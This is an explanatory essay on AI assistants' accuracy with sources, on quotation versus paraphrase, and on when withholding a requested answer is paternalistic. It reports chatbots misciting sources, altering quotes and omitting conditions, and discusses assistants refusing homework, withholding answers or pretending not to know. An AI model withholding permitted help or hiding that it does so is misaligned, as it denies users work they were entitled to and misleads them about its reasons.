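For the EBU and BBC's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), journalists at 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries graded 2,709 answers that the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity gave to questions about the news in May and June 2025. They found at least one significant problem in 45 percent of the answers.

Sourcing was the most common problem, affecting 31 percent of answers. This category includes claims that the cited source didn't support and answers that gave no source. Significant inaccuracies affected 20 percent of answers, and missing context affected 14 percent. Gemini raised the average, with significant problems in 76 percent of its answers, compared with 30 to 37 percent for the other three.

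One of Gemini's answers combined several of these faults. When asked in French whether Elon Musk had given a Nazi salute, Gemini treated a satirical segment on Radio France as serious reporting. It also changed the words of a quotation and linked to a video from the Telegraph, a British newspaper, that contained none of the information in the answer.

The rate of problems varied widely with the type of question. The journalists found significant problems other than sourcing in 48 percent of answers about whether Donald Trump was starting a trade war, but in only 9 percent of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup. An assistant's average error rate is therefore a poor guide to whether a particular answer needs checking.

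The graders worked for news organisations that want more control over how AI companies use their articles, which may have made them strict. They also didn't grade answers written by people, so the study can't show how much better a journalist would have done.

### How do current models compare?

Newer models have replaced the ones in both studies, and error rates can change quickly. In the BBC's own results, the share of answers with a significant problem fell from 51 percent in an earlier round, published in February 2025, to 37 percent in the later one.

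A test from August 2026 is more encouraging about today's chatbots, though it measured something different. NPR and NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, wrote 30 questions based on false stories spread by China, Iran and Russia and put them to six chatbots and four search engines. *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) describes one example, a question about why Ukraine had bombed a monastery in Kyiv that Russia had in fact shelled. *AI chatbots may be better than search engines* (Huo, 2026) reports that the chatbots mostly debunked the falsehoods and did better than the search engines, but the AI summaries above search results did worse.

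A chatbot may reject false stories but still leave out a qualification when it reports a true one. *Three separate audits, three research teams, one common failure* (Jordaan, 2026) describes audits in which chatbots could get the facts right but fail on context and judgement. None of this evidence gives a current figure for how often summaries overstate a study or cite a page that doesn't support them. The 2025 rates are probably too high for current models, but it would be rash to assume the problem has gone.

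### When only the original words will do

For some tasks, even a very low error rate isn't low enough. Suppose a supply contract includes this clause:

*Either party may end this agreement on 30 days' written notice given after the first 12 months.*

A lawyer asks an AI assistant to summarise a clause that lets either party end a contract on 30 days' written notice, given after the first 12 months. The assistant writes, "Either party can end the contract on 30 days' written notice." The summary is clear, and almost every word of it comes from the clause, but it leaves out the 12-month condition. The lawyer's client, who signed on 1 January, gives notice on 1 March and expects to be free by April. The notice has no effect, and the client can't leave until the end of the following January. If the contract requires the client to buy £5,000 of goods a month, the client must buy another £50,000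 of goods over the ten extra months.

The rest of the summary could be perfect. If it made 20 statements about the contract and got 19 right, it would be 95 percent accurate, which is no comfort to the client. Small error rates also add up over a long document. If each statement had a 98 percent chance of being right, independently of the others, the chance that all 20 were right would be:

0.98²⁰ ≈ 0.67

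So about a third of such summaries would contain at least one mistake. That may be fine for someone who wants a rough idea of what the contract covers, but a lawyer advising a client needs to read the clause itself.

Statutes and drug instructions need the same care. Courts apply the exact words a legislature passed. People who take methotrexate for arthritis usually take it once a week, and taking the same dose every day can be fatal, so a summary that gave the dose but left out "weekly" would be dangerous. Anyone quoting a source also needs its exact words, because putting a paraphrase in quotation marks misquotes the source even if the meaning is the same.

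The original wording also matters when people disagree about what a text means. If a lease bans "pets" and a tenant has a guide dog, the dispute may depend on whether a working dog is a pet. An assistant that paraphrased the rule as "no animals" would decide that question against the tenant without appearing to interpret anything.

### Do people follow the links?

Most AI search tools provide links, so in principle anyone can check. Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* (2025) used browsing records from 900 American adults to see how often people do check. These adults made 68,879 Google searches in March 2025, and 18 percent of those searches produced an AI summary.

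| What people did next | With an AI summary | Without one |
|---|---|---|
| Clicked an ordinary search result | 8% | 15% |
| Clicked a link in the summary | 1% | – |
| Ended their browsing session | 26% | 16% |

The summaries may not have caused the whole difference. Google showed them for 53 percent of searches with ten or more words but only 8 percent of searches with one or two, and people who type a full question may be easier to satisfy with a short answer. But the 1 percent figure doesn't depend on that comparison, and it shows that people almost never opened the sources behind the summary, whatever they were searching for.

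People report checking far more often than Pew's records show. In Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and news report 2025* (2025), 33 percent of those who had seen AI search answers said they always or often clicked the links. If a third of people had clicked a link in even one summary out of ten, they alone would have produced clicks on more than 3 percent of visits, which is more than Pew recorded. The two studies covered different countries and months, but people probably also overestimate how often they check.

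Later surveys share this weakness. Reeves (2026), in *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms*, reports a British study that Ipsos ran for a publishers' association. In it, 26 percent of ChatGPT users said they would click at least one link to a media site in an answer, compared with 34 percent for a Google search with an AI summary.

The most striking figure from 2026 is easy to misread. In a survey covering 27 countries and territories, only 4 percent of people said they always or often clicked through from chatbots to news sources, compared with 19 percent for search engines. As Reuters Institute's *Our podcast* (2026) explains, the gap exists largely because few people get news from chatbots at all. About 10 percent had done so in the past week. Among people who do use chatbots for news, 42 percent said they always or often clicked through, according to Press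 Gazette. The two figures fit together:

10% × 42% ≈ 4%

The Decoder reports that 44 percent of chatbot users who clicked through did so to verify facts and 43 percent to check the source. It adds that both reasons were far more common among these users than among people coming from search engines or social media.

### What happens when people are told to check?

*Responsible use of generative AI in Chinese vocational education* (Ma, Yue and Li, 2026) reports an eye-tracking experiment in which 96 vocational students in China were randomly assigned to use ChatGPT, ordinary web search or both. The students worked through two problems about the rules for online purchases, and the researchers told all of them to verify what they found.

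| | ChatGPT only | Web search only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of viewing time spent on source information | 11.8% | 22.7% | 27.9% |
| Tried to check a claim against a second source | 25% | 69% | 78% |
| Copied AI text directly | 44% | 0% | 13% |
| Trust in the tool, out of 5 | 4.2 | 3.4 | 3.7 |
| Minutes spent on both problems | 24.2 | 29.1 | 26.8 |

The students with only ChatGPT trusted their tool most and checked least, but the comparison is unfair because they weren't allowed to open outside web pages. The closest they could come to checking a claim was to ask ChatGPT for another source.

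The group with both tools is more informative because these students could have copied ChatGPT's answer and stopped. Even so, 25 of the 32 compared sources, and the group took less than three minutes longer than the ChatGPT group. They also scored highest on the second problem, though the graders gave marks for the quality of the sources, which favoured students who could open them. The experiment suggests that people will check an AI's answer when someone asks them to and they can easily search the web. It doesn't show that they would check unprompted, and Pew's records suggest that they mostly wouldn't.

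### Shorter paths to the source

A reader given a link to a 40-page contract still has to find the right sentence. *Traceable Text* (Kambhamettu, Flores and Head, 2024) describes a reading tool that removes most of that work. The tool shows the summary and the source side by side, and when the reader points at a phrase in the summary, it highlights the matching passage in the source.

One study tested links from AI summaries of medical notes to the original notes with 20 people, most of them from a hospital's patient and family advisory council. In half the test, the summaries contained real mistakes by GPT-4, and people could answer the questions correctly only if they noticed that the summary and the note disagreed. Without the links, they got 12.5 percent of these questions right. With the links, they got 70 percent right and took 1.8 minutes per question instead of 2.9.

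Without links, people given a note and a faulty summary of it got seven out of eight questions wrong, even though the notes were typically only about 300 words long. These readers were about as confident in their answers as people who had the links. So giving readers the original may do little if they can't easily see which part of it to compare with which part of the summary.

When experts had already corrected the summaries, people answered 90 percent of questions correctly with links and 75 percent without, a difference that could be due to chance. The test was small, and people knew they would have to answer questions, so it shows that links help people who are already checking. Links may help people less when they aren't looking for mistakes. In the gardening experiments, adding links to ChatGPT's answers didn't restore the depth of people's advice.

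The links can be wrong. Doctors who reviewed 159 links found 129 completely correct, 18 slightly off in meaning and 12 incorrect. Kambhamettu and colleagues warn that a bad link could make a false claim look well supported. Having people check every link in advance is slow, since experts spent 10 to 25 minutes on each note and its summary.

Links from a summary also can't lead readers to something the summary leaves out. A lawyer who pointed at "30 days' written notice" would see the clause and probably notice the condition the summary omitted, but only because it was in the same sentence. As a partial remedy, the tool lets readers hold down a key to highlight every passage in the source that the summary covers. The lawyer could then look for exceptions in the unmarked text.

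### Easier to check or more useful to read

An assistant can also make checking easier by staying closer to the source's own words. Worledge, Hashimoto and Guestrin (2024), in *The Extractive-Abstractive Spectrum*, describe five kinds of answer, from pure extract to free composition. Here is how each might look if the lawyer asked in March whether the client could leave the supply contract:

| Kind of answer | Example |
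|---|---|
| Extract | The whole clause, word for word |
| Quotation | Your client can leave only on "written notice given after the first 12 months" |
| Paraphrase | After the first year, either side can leave by giving 30 days' notice in writing |
| Conclusion from the source | Your client can't give notice until January |
| Answer with added claims | Your client can't give notice until January, but suppliers often agree to an early exit for a fee |

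The lawyer can check the quotation by finding it in the contract and making sure that nothing nearby changes its meaning. To check the paraphrase, they also have to compare the wording. To check the conclusion, they have to look up when the contract started and redo the reasoning. The final answer includes a claim about suppliers that the contract can't support.

The faulty summary in the earlier example is neither a paraphrase of the clause nor a valid conclusion from it. "You can leave after a year" doesn't imply "you can leave", so dropping the condition added a claim the clause doesn't support. An assistant can safely leave out a detail that doesn't limit the claim, such as the address for the notice, if the reader doesn't need it.

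Worledge and colleagues had 31 people rate how seven systems, including the 2024 version of Google's Gemini, answered 480 questions. As answers moved away from the sources' wording, people rated them as much as 200 percent more useful. But the share of sentences fully supported by their citations fell by as much as half, and people took up to three times as long to check a sentence. Just paraphrasing the quotations increased checking time by more than 40 percent.

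The raters often couldn't tell whether an answer was correct, so "useful" here means it seemed relevant, concise and well written. That makes the trade-off more worrying, because the answers people liked best also had the weakest support. Gemini's answers seemed about as useful as the best of the others, but its citations fully supported only 15 percent of its sentences.

Part of the problem was that some systems wrote an answer first and looked for sources afterwards. They did worse than Worledge and colleagues' own systems, which chose quotations first and then rewrote them. At least 95 percent of the citations from those quote-first systems supported something in the sentence they were attached to. Quoting first also lets a simple program confirm that a quotation appears word for word in the source, so nobody has to trust a second AI to judge whether a paraphrase is fair.

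Quotations are sometimes a poor answer, though. One question in the study asked whether the directors of two films came from the same country. Quotations about each film left the reader to work out the answer, while a one-sentence conclusion stated it. Worledge and colleagues therefore recommend suiting the kind of answer to the job, with extracts or quotations for lawyers searching legal documents and for medical staff reading patients' records. An assistant could also give the lawyer a conclusion with the relevant clause quoted underneath.

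Sarkar, Poelitz and Kewenig (2026), in *From Binary Groundedness to Support Relations*, propose labelling each statement with how the source supports it, for instance as a quotation, a paraphrase, a deduction or a deduction that depends on an assumption. In their example, a company report lists revenue of $847.2 million. If someone asks about revenue, an assistant can copy that figure. If they ask whether the company is doing well, the assistant has to decide what "well" means and which parts of the report count as evidence. Both answers might carry the same citation mark, but the second needs much more scrutiny.

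Such labels could help readers who have time to check only two or three statements. Sarkar and colleagues haven't tested them yet, and an assistant would have to apply them correctly. An assistant that dropped the 12-month condition by mistake would probably label its summary of the clause a paraphrase, which would give the lawyer less reason to check the original.

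## Is it paternalistic to withhold an answer someone asked for?

When a student asks for a solution and the assistant offers only a hint, it turns down the request, supposedly for the student's own good. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism* calls an act paternalistic when it interferes with someone's liberty or autonomy, is done without their consent, and is done only because it is believed to benefit them.

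Withholding an answer doesn't always meet these conditions. A student who turns on a study mode has consented to getting hints. If a company stops its assistant from writing essays because universities complained, it is protecting itself rather than the student. Whether a hint interferes with anyone's liberty is also debatable, since the student can open another chatbot. The encyclopedia counts withholding information as a clear case of interference when the person has a right to it. Patients plausibly have a right to know their diagnosis, but a right to have a chatbot solve an equation is less obvious.

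### The case for withholding

Paternalism can sometimes be justified, and the argument for it here runs as follows:

1. The user has a longer-term aim, such as passing a test or learning to program.
2. Getting the finished answer now would set that aim back.
3. The user doesn't see this, or underestimates it.
4. The assistant has enough information to tell that all of this is true.

So the assistant should withhold the answer, at least for now.

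Suppose a programmer asks for code to convert the dates in a report due at noon. They may hope to become a better programmer, but this morning they need to finish the report. Shen and Tamkin's experiment suggests that they will learn less if AI writes the code, but that matters only if they will later have to write such code alone. They may already know they will learn less and not mind. The assistant also can't tell from one request whether they are a beginner or have converted dates a hundred times.

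The argument for withholding an answer is much stronger when a pupil pastes in a homework question. Homework is for practice, the Turkish trial showed that answers on demand can lower exam scores, and pupils often misjudge which way of studying teaches them more. The philosopher John Stuart Mill also put the burden of proof on those who object to paternalism when it concerns a child, but on those who favour it when it concerns an adult of sound mind.

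The same homework question could come from a parent checking an answer, a teacher writing a mark scheme, or a pupil who has already spent an hour on it. A teacher who sets up an AI tutor for a class knows far more about the pupils than the AI does, so they are better placed to decide when it should withhold answers.

In the third case, someone tells an assistant on Monday that they want to learn Spanish and asks it to make them try first, so the assistant doesn't have to guess their aim. On Thursday, stuck on a verb, they ask for the answer. They may understand that it won't help them learn, and simply be tired. The argument depends on users misjudging how an answer will affect their learning, but this person's problem is temptation. Their request on Monday is what supports withholding the answer.

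*HumanAgencyBench* (2025) tests how well AI assistants support people's control over their own lives. Its marking scheme for encouraging learning deducts seven points for a complete solution and five for a method that requires no thinking from the user. That is a sensible way to mark a reply to the Spanish learner, but it would penalise the reply the programmer needs.

### What people want now and what they would endorse later

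The Spanish learner wants the answer now but might later be glad not to have got it. Ben-Moshe argues in *Internal and External Paternalism* that overriding people's wishes is easier to justify by their own deeper values than by someone else's. In one example, a doctor gives a Jehovah's Witness blood that the patient has refused, because society considers the patient's religious beliefs mistaken. In another, a man paralyzed in a riding accident asks doctors to disconnect his ventilator. Two years earlier, he had told his wife that he would never prefer death, whatever his physical condition. An intern who opposes his request is at least appealing to values that he once expressed.

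The learner's request on Monday is the same kind of evidence about something much less serious. It isn't proof, because the learner may have since given up on Spanish or may need a quick answer at a ticket counter in Madrid. The assistant can remind them of what they asked for and check whether they still want it.

Without an earlier request, developers have to guess what users would endorse, and may assume it is whatever the developers already favour. Users can also be wrong about what helps them, as the Berlin students were about reading first. This is why Fischer and colleagues warn that paternalistic rules based on such beliefs may backfire.

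### Epistemic paternalism

Philosophers use the term "epistemic paternalism" for interfering with someone's inquiry, without their consent, to improve their beliefs or understanding. Alvin Goldman started the modern debate in 1991. A standard example is a judge who keeps a defendant's past crimes from a jury because jurors might give them too much weight.

In *Epistemic Paternalism*, Ahlstrom-Vij (2013) argues that paternalistic interference is sometimes justified because people overrate their own reasoning. They can see why others need advice and reasoning aids but not why they do themselves, so offering help isn't enough. That would explain why a student might ignore a warning about copying answers.

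The jury is a poor model for homework, though. A judge withholds evidence to make jurors more likely to believe the truth. An assistant that withholds a correct answer leaves the student with one fewer true belief, at least for the moment, so the benefit must be something else, such as understanding or skill. *Epistemic paternalism and epistemic value* argues for broadening Goldman's approach to count benefits other than true beliefs.

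In *Knowing and Not-knowing for your own good*, Bullock asks why it would be good for people to know or understand more. If the reason is that their lives go better, the same reasoning would sometimes justify deceiving them, as when a doctor prescribes a placebo. If knowledge is good for its own sake, it will rarely be valuable enough to justify interfering with someone's freedom. Jackson, in *What's Epistemic about Epistemic Paternalism?*, quotes Bullock's example of someone who secretly plays physics lectures to a sleeping person with no interest in physics. The sleeper would have good reason to complain even if the lectures taught them some physics.

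An assistant that made the busy programmer work out the date formats would be open to a similar complaint, because the programmer might understand dates slightly better afterward but hadn't asked for a lesson.

### Reasons to give the answer

Adults may choose convenience even when it has drawbacks. *SIGMA* (2026), a paper that sets out principles for an AI model's behaviour, calls it "both disrespectful and usually mistaken" to withhold help on the assumption that a person can't handle it. It recommends pointing out risks the person may not have considered and then respecting their choice.

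Mill's example of a damaged bridge supports a similar rule. If someone is about to cross and you can't warn them, you may hold them back long enough to find out whether they know about the damage. Under what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls soft paternalism, you must let them cross if they do know. An assistant can give a warning, so it could tell a student once that copying the solution will leave them less prepared for the test, then provide the solution if they still want it.

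*Situating Vulnerability* (2026), a paper on the ethics of humanlike AI, doubts that agreement of this kind shows much, because people who have gradually handed their judgement over to an AI may be entirely satisfied with that. This is possible, but if neither requests nor satisfaction count as evidence of what people want, a developer could justify overriding anyone. The paper recommends looking at how people reach a decision, including whether they had real alternatives and could disagree. An assistant that never gives an answer also does badly by that standard.

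Another objection is that the assistant often lacks the facts it needs to decide what to withhold. Joshi (2025), in *Science Communication, Paternalism, and Spillovers*, points out that pieces of evidence interact, so interfering with someone's view of one question can distort their view of another. Suppose an assistant leaves a large repair estimate out of its account of the library report, because council members tend to give such figures too much weight. A member who knows how much the council has insured the building for would have seen from the estimate that the cover was too low. The assistant couldn't have foreseen this without knowing the insured amount.

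Withholding an answer also delays people, including those who gain nothing from the wait. Suppose an assistant spends two minutes on hints before every answer, and one user in ten is trying to learn. For each learner, nine other people lose a total of 18 minutes. The hints would have to be very good to justify that. The assistant could instead ask people whether they want to learn, which takes a few seconds.

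### People who can't use the original

Redirecting people to a source works only if they can use it. If they can't, a redirect with no other help amounts to a refusal. A page number is useless to a tenant who reads only Portuguese and asks what an English lease says about repairs. A scanned document may be equally useless to a blind person whose screen reader can't find any text in it, and a report of a medical trial may be little better for a patient who doesn't know what a hazard ratio is. Someone who needs one sentence from an article may have to pay $40 to see it.

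These people can still benefit from the source if the assistant helps them use it. It could translate the repairs clause and show the original English beside the translation, so the tenant can show the exact words to the landlord or to a friend who reads English. It could turn the scan into text, or explain the hazard ratio next to the sentence that reports it. If an article is behind a paywall, it could look for a free copy, or work from the abstract and tell the reader so.

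A bad synthesis can do the most harm to the people who most need one, because people who can't read the original are also less able to catch the assistant's mistakes. Voinea and colleagues note that multilingual students, students with disabilities and students from poorer families often have less access to the teaching and resources that careful checking requires.

In the Berlin experiment, having an AI tutor raised scores by about 0.35 SD among students who had done worse on an earlier test and by about 0.18 SD among the rest. The abstract presents this difference as a finding, but it could easily be due to chance, so it is weak evidence that restricting help does the most harm to students who find the material hardest.

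Difficulty with a source is separate from needing practice. A student who reads only Portuguese should get a maths problem in Portuguese, but they still need to try to solve it.

### Why satisfaction can't settle the question

If people could tell which kind of help was best for them, developers could ask them. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, showed 199 people photos of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a low-carbohydrate one that tasted similar. Most participants received suggestions from a simulated AI, which the researchers had set to misidentify the ingredient in a quarter of the meals.

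Two simple designs showed the suggestion and an explanation at once. Three others, which the researchers call "cognitive forcing" designs, were meant to make people think first. Depending on the design, people had to decide before seeing the suggestion, wait 30 seconds for it, or click a button to get it.

| | No AI | Simple designs | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followed the AI when it chose the wrong ingredient | – | 64% | 48% |
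| Chose the right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Chose the right ingredient, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Would like to use it often, out of 5 | 3.1 | 3.8 | 3.6 |

Cognitive forcing made people less likely to follow the AI's mistakes, but it didn't improve their choices overall. People may also have rejected some good suggestions.

When the AI was wrong, people tended to do best with the designs they liked and trusted least, although the difference in average ratings between the simple and cognitive forcing designs could be chance. The conflict was clearest among people who enjoy hard thinking. They liked the forcing designs less than the simple ones, yet when the AI was wrong, forcing raised the share of meals for which they chose both the right ingredient and the best replacement from 2 to 11 percent. Among everyone else, that share rose only from 3 to 6 percent,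 which could be chance. Both groups became much better at choosing the ingredient alone, so the difference between the groups may be smaller than it looks.

A developer who kept the design users liked best could therefore have chosen one that led them to accept more mistakes. A low rating doesn't show that a design works, either, since people also dislike having their time wasted. To find out whether a design works, developers have to measure how well people decide or what they can do afterwards.

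### Withholding openly

During the 30-second wait, the screen displayed "AI is processing the image", although there was no real AI and nothing to process. That is a minor pretence in an experiment, but a product that did the same would be deceiving its users.

An assistant can withhold an answer openly by saying that it is starting with a hint and will give the full solution if asked. The user can then disagree. If the assistant instead claims not to know, or presents a deliberately poor explanation as the best available, the user can't override the decision because they don't know about it. They might conclude that the problem has no solution, or that they are too slow to follow a good explanation. If they discover the truth, they will have reason to doubt the assistant the next time it says it doesn't know.

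Offering a hint first while keeping the answer available is a kind of "nudge", which changes how people see their options without removing any. The usual example is a cafeteria that puts healthy food at eye level. Jackson thinks nudges may be one of the few clearly justified forms of epistemic paternalism, because information has to come in some order. The same reasoning applies to an assistant, which has to present something first.

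Some nudges work without people noticing them, but telling people about a nudge needn't make it less effective. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a study of end-of-life care in which a default option worked just as well when people knew it had been chosen because defaults are usually effective. Buçinca and colleagues could have told people that they had 30 seconds to think before the suggestion appeared. They didn't test that message, so we don't know whether it would have worked as well as the false one.

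## How should an assistant decide what to give?

A hint helps some people and annoys others, and an assistant often has only a line or two of text to tell them apart. Many models tend to help too much unless they are constrained.

### What models do by default

Teo and colleagues showed each AI model a simulated student's reasoning 50 characters at a time and found that the models step in early and reveal too much.

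In one brain teaser, BEETROOT turns into YOURSELF over several steps, and the student must work out what advice this represents. The student had barely begun to describe the puzzle when GPT-5.2 told it that BEETROOT sounds like "be true to", which gives "be true to yourself". A person who saw the same puzzle read much more of the student's reasoning, then suggested saying the phrase aloud.

The four models behaved very differently in maths:

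| Model | Stepped in, all problems | Stepped in when the student would have been right | Share of reasoning seen first |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 100% | 100% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 97% | 95% | 15% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 81% | 74% | 33% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 37% | 13% | 46% |

The student could solve 70 percent of these problems alone, so it needed help with about 30 percent. Gemini 3 Flash came fairly close to stepping in at that rate. The other three models came close only when the researchers showed them the whole attempt and whether the answer was right. Telling models to step in only if truly necessary made little difference, so developers may need to do more than add a line to the prompt.

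About a quarter of the models' messages turned a wrong answer into a right one, and 5 percent did the reverse. To see whether the help carried over, Teo and colleagues gave the student a new problem that needed the same skill, along with a record of the old one. The student did slightly worse in maths and debugging and slightly better on brain teasers, with no significant gain in any of the three. But a record of its own unaided attempt didn't help either, so the models' messages may not be the reason. A language model given an old problem also doesn't learn from it the way a person does.

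The models in this study watched someone who hadn't asked for anything. In an ordinary chat, the person asks first, and the assistant mainly has to decide how much to give.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI want from their models

*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes the values and behaviour Anthropic wants Claude to have, and Anthropic trains Claude on it. It asks Claude to consider what a person is requesting, the deeper goal behind the request, the person's right to make their own decisions, and their long-term wellbeing. It also asks Claude to care about wellbeing "without being paternalistic or dishonest".

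The constitution accepts reliance on Claude if the person would endorse it on reflection. Someone who asks for code may not want to learn how to write it, but the situation is different if they have said they want to get better at programming. This test is enough to decide the case of the programmer with a noon deadline and probably that of the Spanish learner, but not that of a pupil who pastes in a homework question without comment, because Claude has to guess what the pupil would endorse.

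Anthropic deliberately leaves such cases to judgement. Askell and colleagues argue that rules often fail in situations nobody foresaw. They think rules make most sense when mistakes would be very serious, when the model's judgement may be unreliable, or when people could otherwise manipulate it. By that standard, always quoting the clause when answering a legal question would be a good rule. Homework is harder because a rule to give hints first would frustrate parents and teachers, but without one, pupils who discover that they can get the answers by claiming to be teachers will keep doing so.

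OpenAI's equivalent document is the Model Spec. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, which OpenAI published in October 2026, also calls for good judgement in situations that instructions don't cover. The Spec's five values include human agency and faithfulness to human intent. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), human agency means strengthening people's ability to "understand, choose and act for themselves". These two values can conflict when a pupil intends to copy an answer.

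Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, quotes the passage that addresses this conflict most directly. OpenAI doesn't want a model that follows instructions only literally or aims for immediate approval, but it also doesn't want one that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants". The model may raise something the user has overlooked, such as that they might regret sending an angry email, but it shouldn't treat its prediction of what they would decide as their actual decision.

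On this reading, ChatGPT could warn a pupil against copying, but it couldn't refuse just because it predicts the pupil will later be glad. Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, complains that many of the Spec's new examples have obvious answers and so don't show what to do in difficult cases.

Neither document is a reliable guide to what the models do. Anthropic acknowledges that Claude may fall short of its constitution, and *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) reports a similar admission from OpenAI.

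### Clues in the conversation

If the choice depends on what a person wants, the assistant has to look for evidence of what they want. Several kinds are common, and all can mislead.

| Evidence | What it suggests | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| "I have a test on this tomorrow" | They will have to do it alone | They may have finished studying and want to check one answer |
| A school's or employer's settings | Someone who knows the users has already chosen | The choice may not suit every user or task |
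| "Show your working" or "[3 marks]" | The question is an assignment | Parents and teachers paste in these questions too |
| A fifth request of the same kind | They aren't picking up the method | They may have 50 to get through and no need to learn it |
| A mistake would be expensive | They should see the source | They may already have it open |

Even an unreliable clue can change the odds a good deal. Suppose 20 percent of the people who send an assistant maths problems want to learn, and that 60 percent of them include marks in brackets, compared with 10 percent of everyone else. When a problem arrives with marks in brackets, the chance that the sender wants to learn is:

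(0.20 × 0.60) ÷ (0.20 × 0.60 + 0.80 × 0.10) = 0.60

These numbers are invented, but they show that one clue could triple the chance and still leave the assistant wrong about four people in ten.

Assistants that remember past conversations have more information to work from, but they can also make more kinds of mistakes. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026), an article in German, explains that under the new Spec, models shouldn't treat a one-off request as a lasting preference. They should also keep what a user has told them separate from what they have inferred, and an inferred preference must never override an explicit instruction. So if a student asks for hints on an algebra problem on Monday, the assistant shouldn't respond with a hint when the student asks about train times on Thursday.

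### Guessing, asking or offering a mode

If the assistant correctly guesses what the user wants, the user loses no time. If it guesses wrong, the user may not notice, especially if they wanted to learn and got a clear, complete answer. The assistant can reduce this problem by stating its assumption, for example, "I've assumed you need this for work, so here is the finished code." A user who wanted to learn can then correct it, while others can ignore the sentence.

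When the clues conflict, it is better to ask, "Do you want the answer or a hint?" According to KIberblick, OpenAI wants its models to ask or state their assumption when something is unclear or sensitive, or when an action would be costly. In the Spec's example, an assistant that automatically pays bills checks with the user before paying a supplier whose bank details have changed. A wrongly chosen hint does much less damage than a payment to a fraudster, so an assistant can offer a hint with less certainty.

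Asking people what they want only shows what they want at that moment. A tired student will probably say "the answer", even if they asked for hints two days ago. A study mode lets people decide before they are stuck, and a school can choose one for a whole class. But people have to know the mode exists and remember to turn it on.

An assistant should probably guess what someone wants when the clues agree and a wrong guess is easy to correct, and ask once when the clues conflict. Modes, such as a study mode, suit courses and long-term goals, where one choice can cover many requests. The assistant should still make it easy to switch, since someone in study mode may need a quick answer about something else.

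### An illustration with numbers

A rough calculation can show how these considerations combine. The numbers are again invented, and everything is in minutes of the user's time. A hint is better than a full answer if:

p × L > (1 − p) × D + g × G

Here p is the probability that the person wants to learn. L is the learning they would lose by getting the full answer, measured as the extra study they would need to make up for it. D is the delay that a hint causes someone who only wants the answer. g is the chance that the hint makes the person give up, and G is how much they lose if they do.

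| | Pupil with homework | Programmer with a report due |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of wanting to learn (p) | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| Learning lost (L) | 15 | 15 |
| Cost of delay (D) | 3 | 5 |
| Chance of giving up (g) | 0.05 | 0.1 |
| Cost of giving up (G) | 20 | 30 |
| Expected cost of the full answer | 12 | 1.5 |
| Expected cost of a hint | 1.6 | 7.5 |

The assistant should give the pupil a hint and the programmer the code. A hint would be better for the programmer only if the chance that they wanted to learn was above 40 percent, with their other numbers unchanged.

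The result can also change during a conversation. Suppose two hints have failed and the pupil writes, "I hate this." If the chance that they will give up has risen to 60 percent, another hint carries an expected loss of 0.2 × 3 + 0.6 × 20 = 12.6 minutes, slightly more than giving the full answer does. The assistant should now explain the solution.

By this method, the expected loss from asking the programmer a 15-second question is 0.55 minutes, compared with 1.5 minutes for giving the full answer. The question itself takes 0.25 minutes, and the other 0.3 accounts for the small chance that they want to learn and then give up on a hint. But the calculation assumes that people reply at once, know what is good for them and don't mind the interruption. If the programmer has gone for coffee and expects to find the code finished, the question could easily delay them by ten minutes.

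The least certain number in the formula is L, the learning lost. Experiments have produced different estimates of its size and sometimes of its direction. For a beginner who couldn't have solved the problem, L could be negative, because a clear explanation would teach them more than a hint. The formula also leaves out the consequences of a wrong answer and any effect on other people, such as a lawyer's client or the families who use a library, so an assistant shouldn't use it to decide how to answer a question about a contract.

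### Six requests

Many good responses combine an answer with something for the person to do or read, although the formula compares only a full answer with a hint. If a council member asks what the library report recommends, the assistant can give the recommendation and its three reasons, then quote the half page on who uses the library and explain that the conclusion depends on it. Quoting the passage is better than linking to it because so few people follow links. How much to answer and how much to leave to the person depends on the request.

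A pupil pastes in the homework question "Solve 3(x − 2) = x + 8. Show your working. [3 marks]" and nothing else. The assistant could ask how far they have got and suggest multiplying out the bracket first. If the pupil has already tried twice and got x = 5 both times, the assistant should explain how to multiply out the bracket. If a parent writes that they are checking their child's work, the assistant should say that x = 7 and show the steps.

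TechRadar's *ChatGPT refusing to do teenagers’ homework is exactly how AI should behave* welcomes a ChatGPT feature that refuses to do teenagers' homework. The headline also includes a reminder that some students have nobody at home to help when they get stuck. A refusal with no explanation or hint would be hardest on those students.

The programmer with a report due at noon should get working code for the dates. If the data don't make it clear whether 03/04 means 3 April or 4 March, the assistant should also ask, because a wrong guess would spoil the report. It asks for that reason, not to teach the programmer. Askell and colleagues give a similar example, in which Claude fixes the bug a user asked about and points out others it notices, but doesn't necessarily fix those.

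If the programmer asks for the same conversion every Friday, they may want to learn how to do it, but a script that runs automatically might suit them better. The assistant can offer both, once, when nothing is due.

Suppose a lawyer asks in March about leaving a client's supply contract, and the client can't give notice until January. The assistant should state that conclusion and quote the whole clause underneath, with its page number. The lawyer should still check whether anyone has amended the contract since the client signed it, because the assistant may have no way of knowing.

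If the lawyer hasn't uploaded the contract, the assistant should ask for it, because the client needs to know what this contract's notice clause says. A confident answer based on what notice clauses usually say would be worse than no answer.

A student wants to cite a trial in which an inhaler reduced asthma attacks. Anyone who cites a study vouches for what it found, so the student should read at least the parts that support the sentence they are writing. The assistant can draft the sentence and show the passages that describe who took part, what the comparison was and how large the effect was. The student would see from these that everyone in the trial had mild asthma. If the assistant has seen only the abstract, it should say so.

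Earlier in the project, the same student may have 40 papers to sort through. Summaries are a sensible way to decide which five to read, as long as the student doesn't cite the other 35 based only on their summaries.

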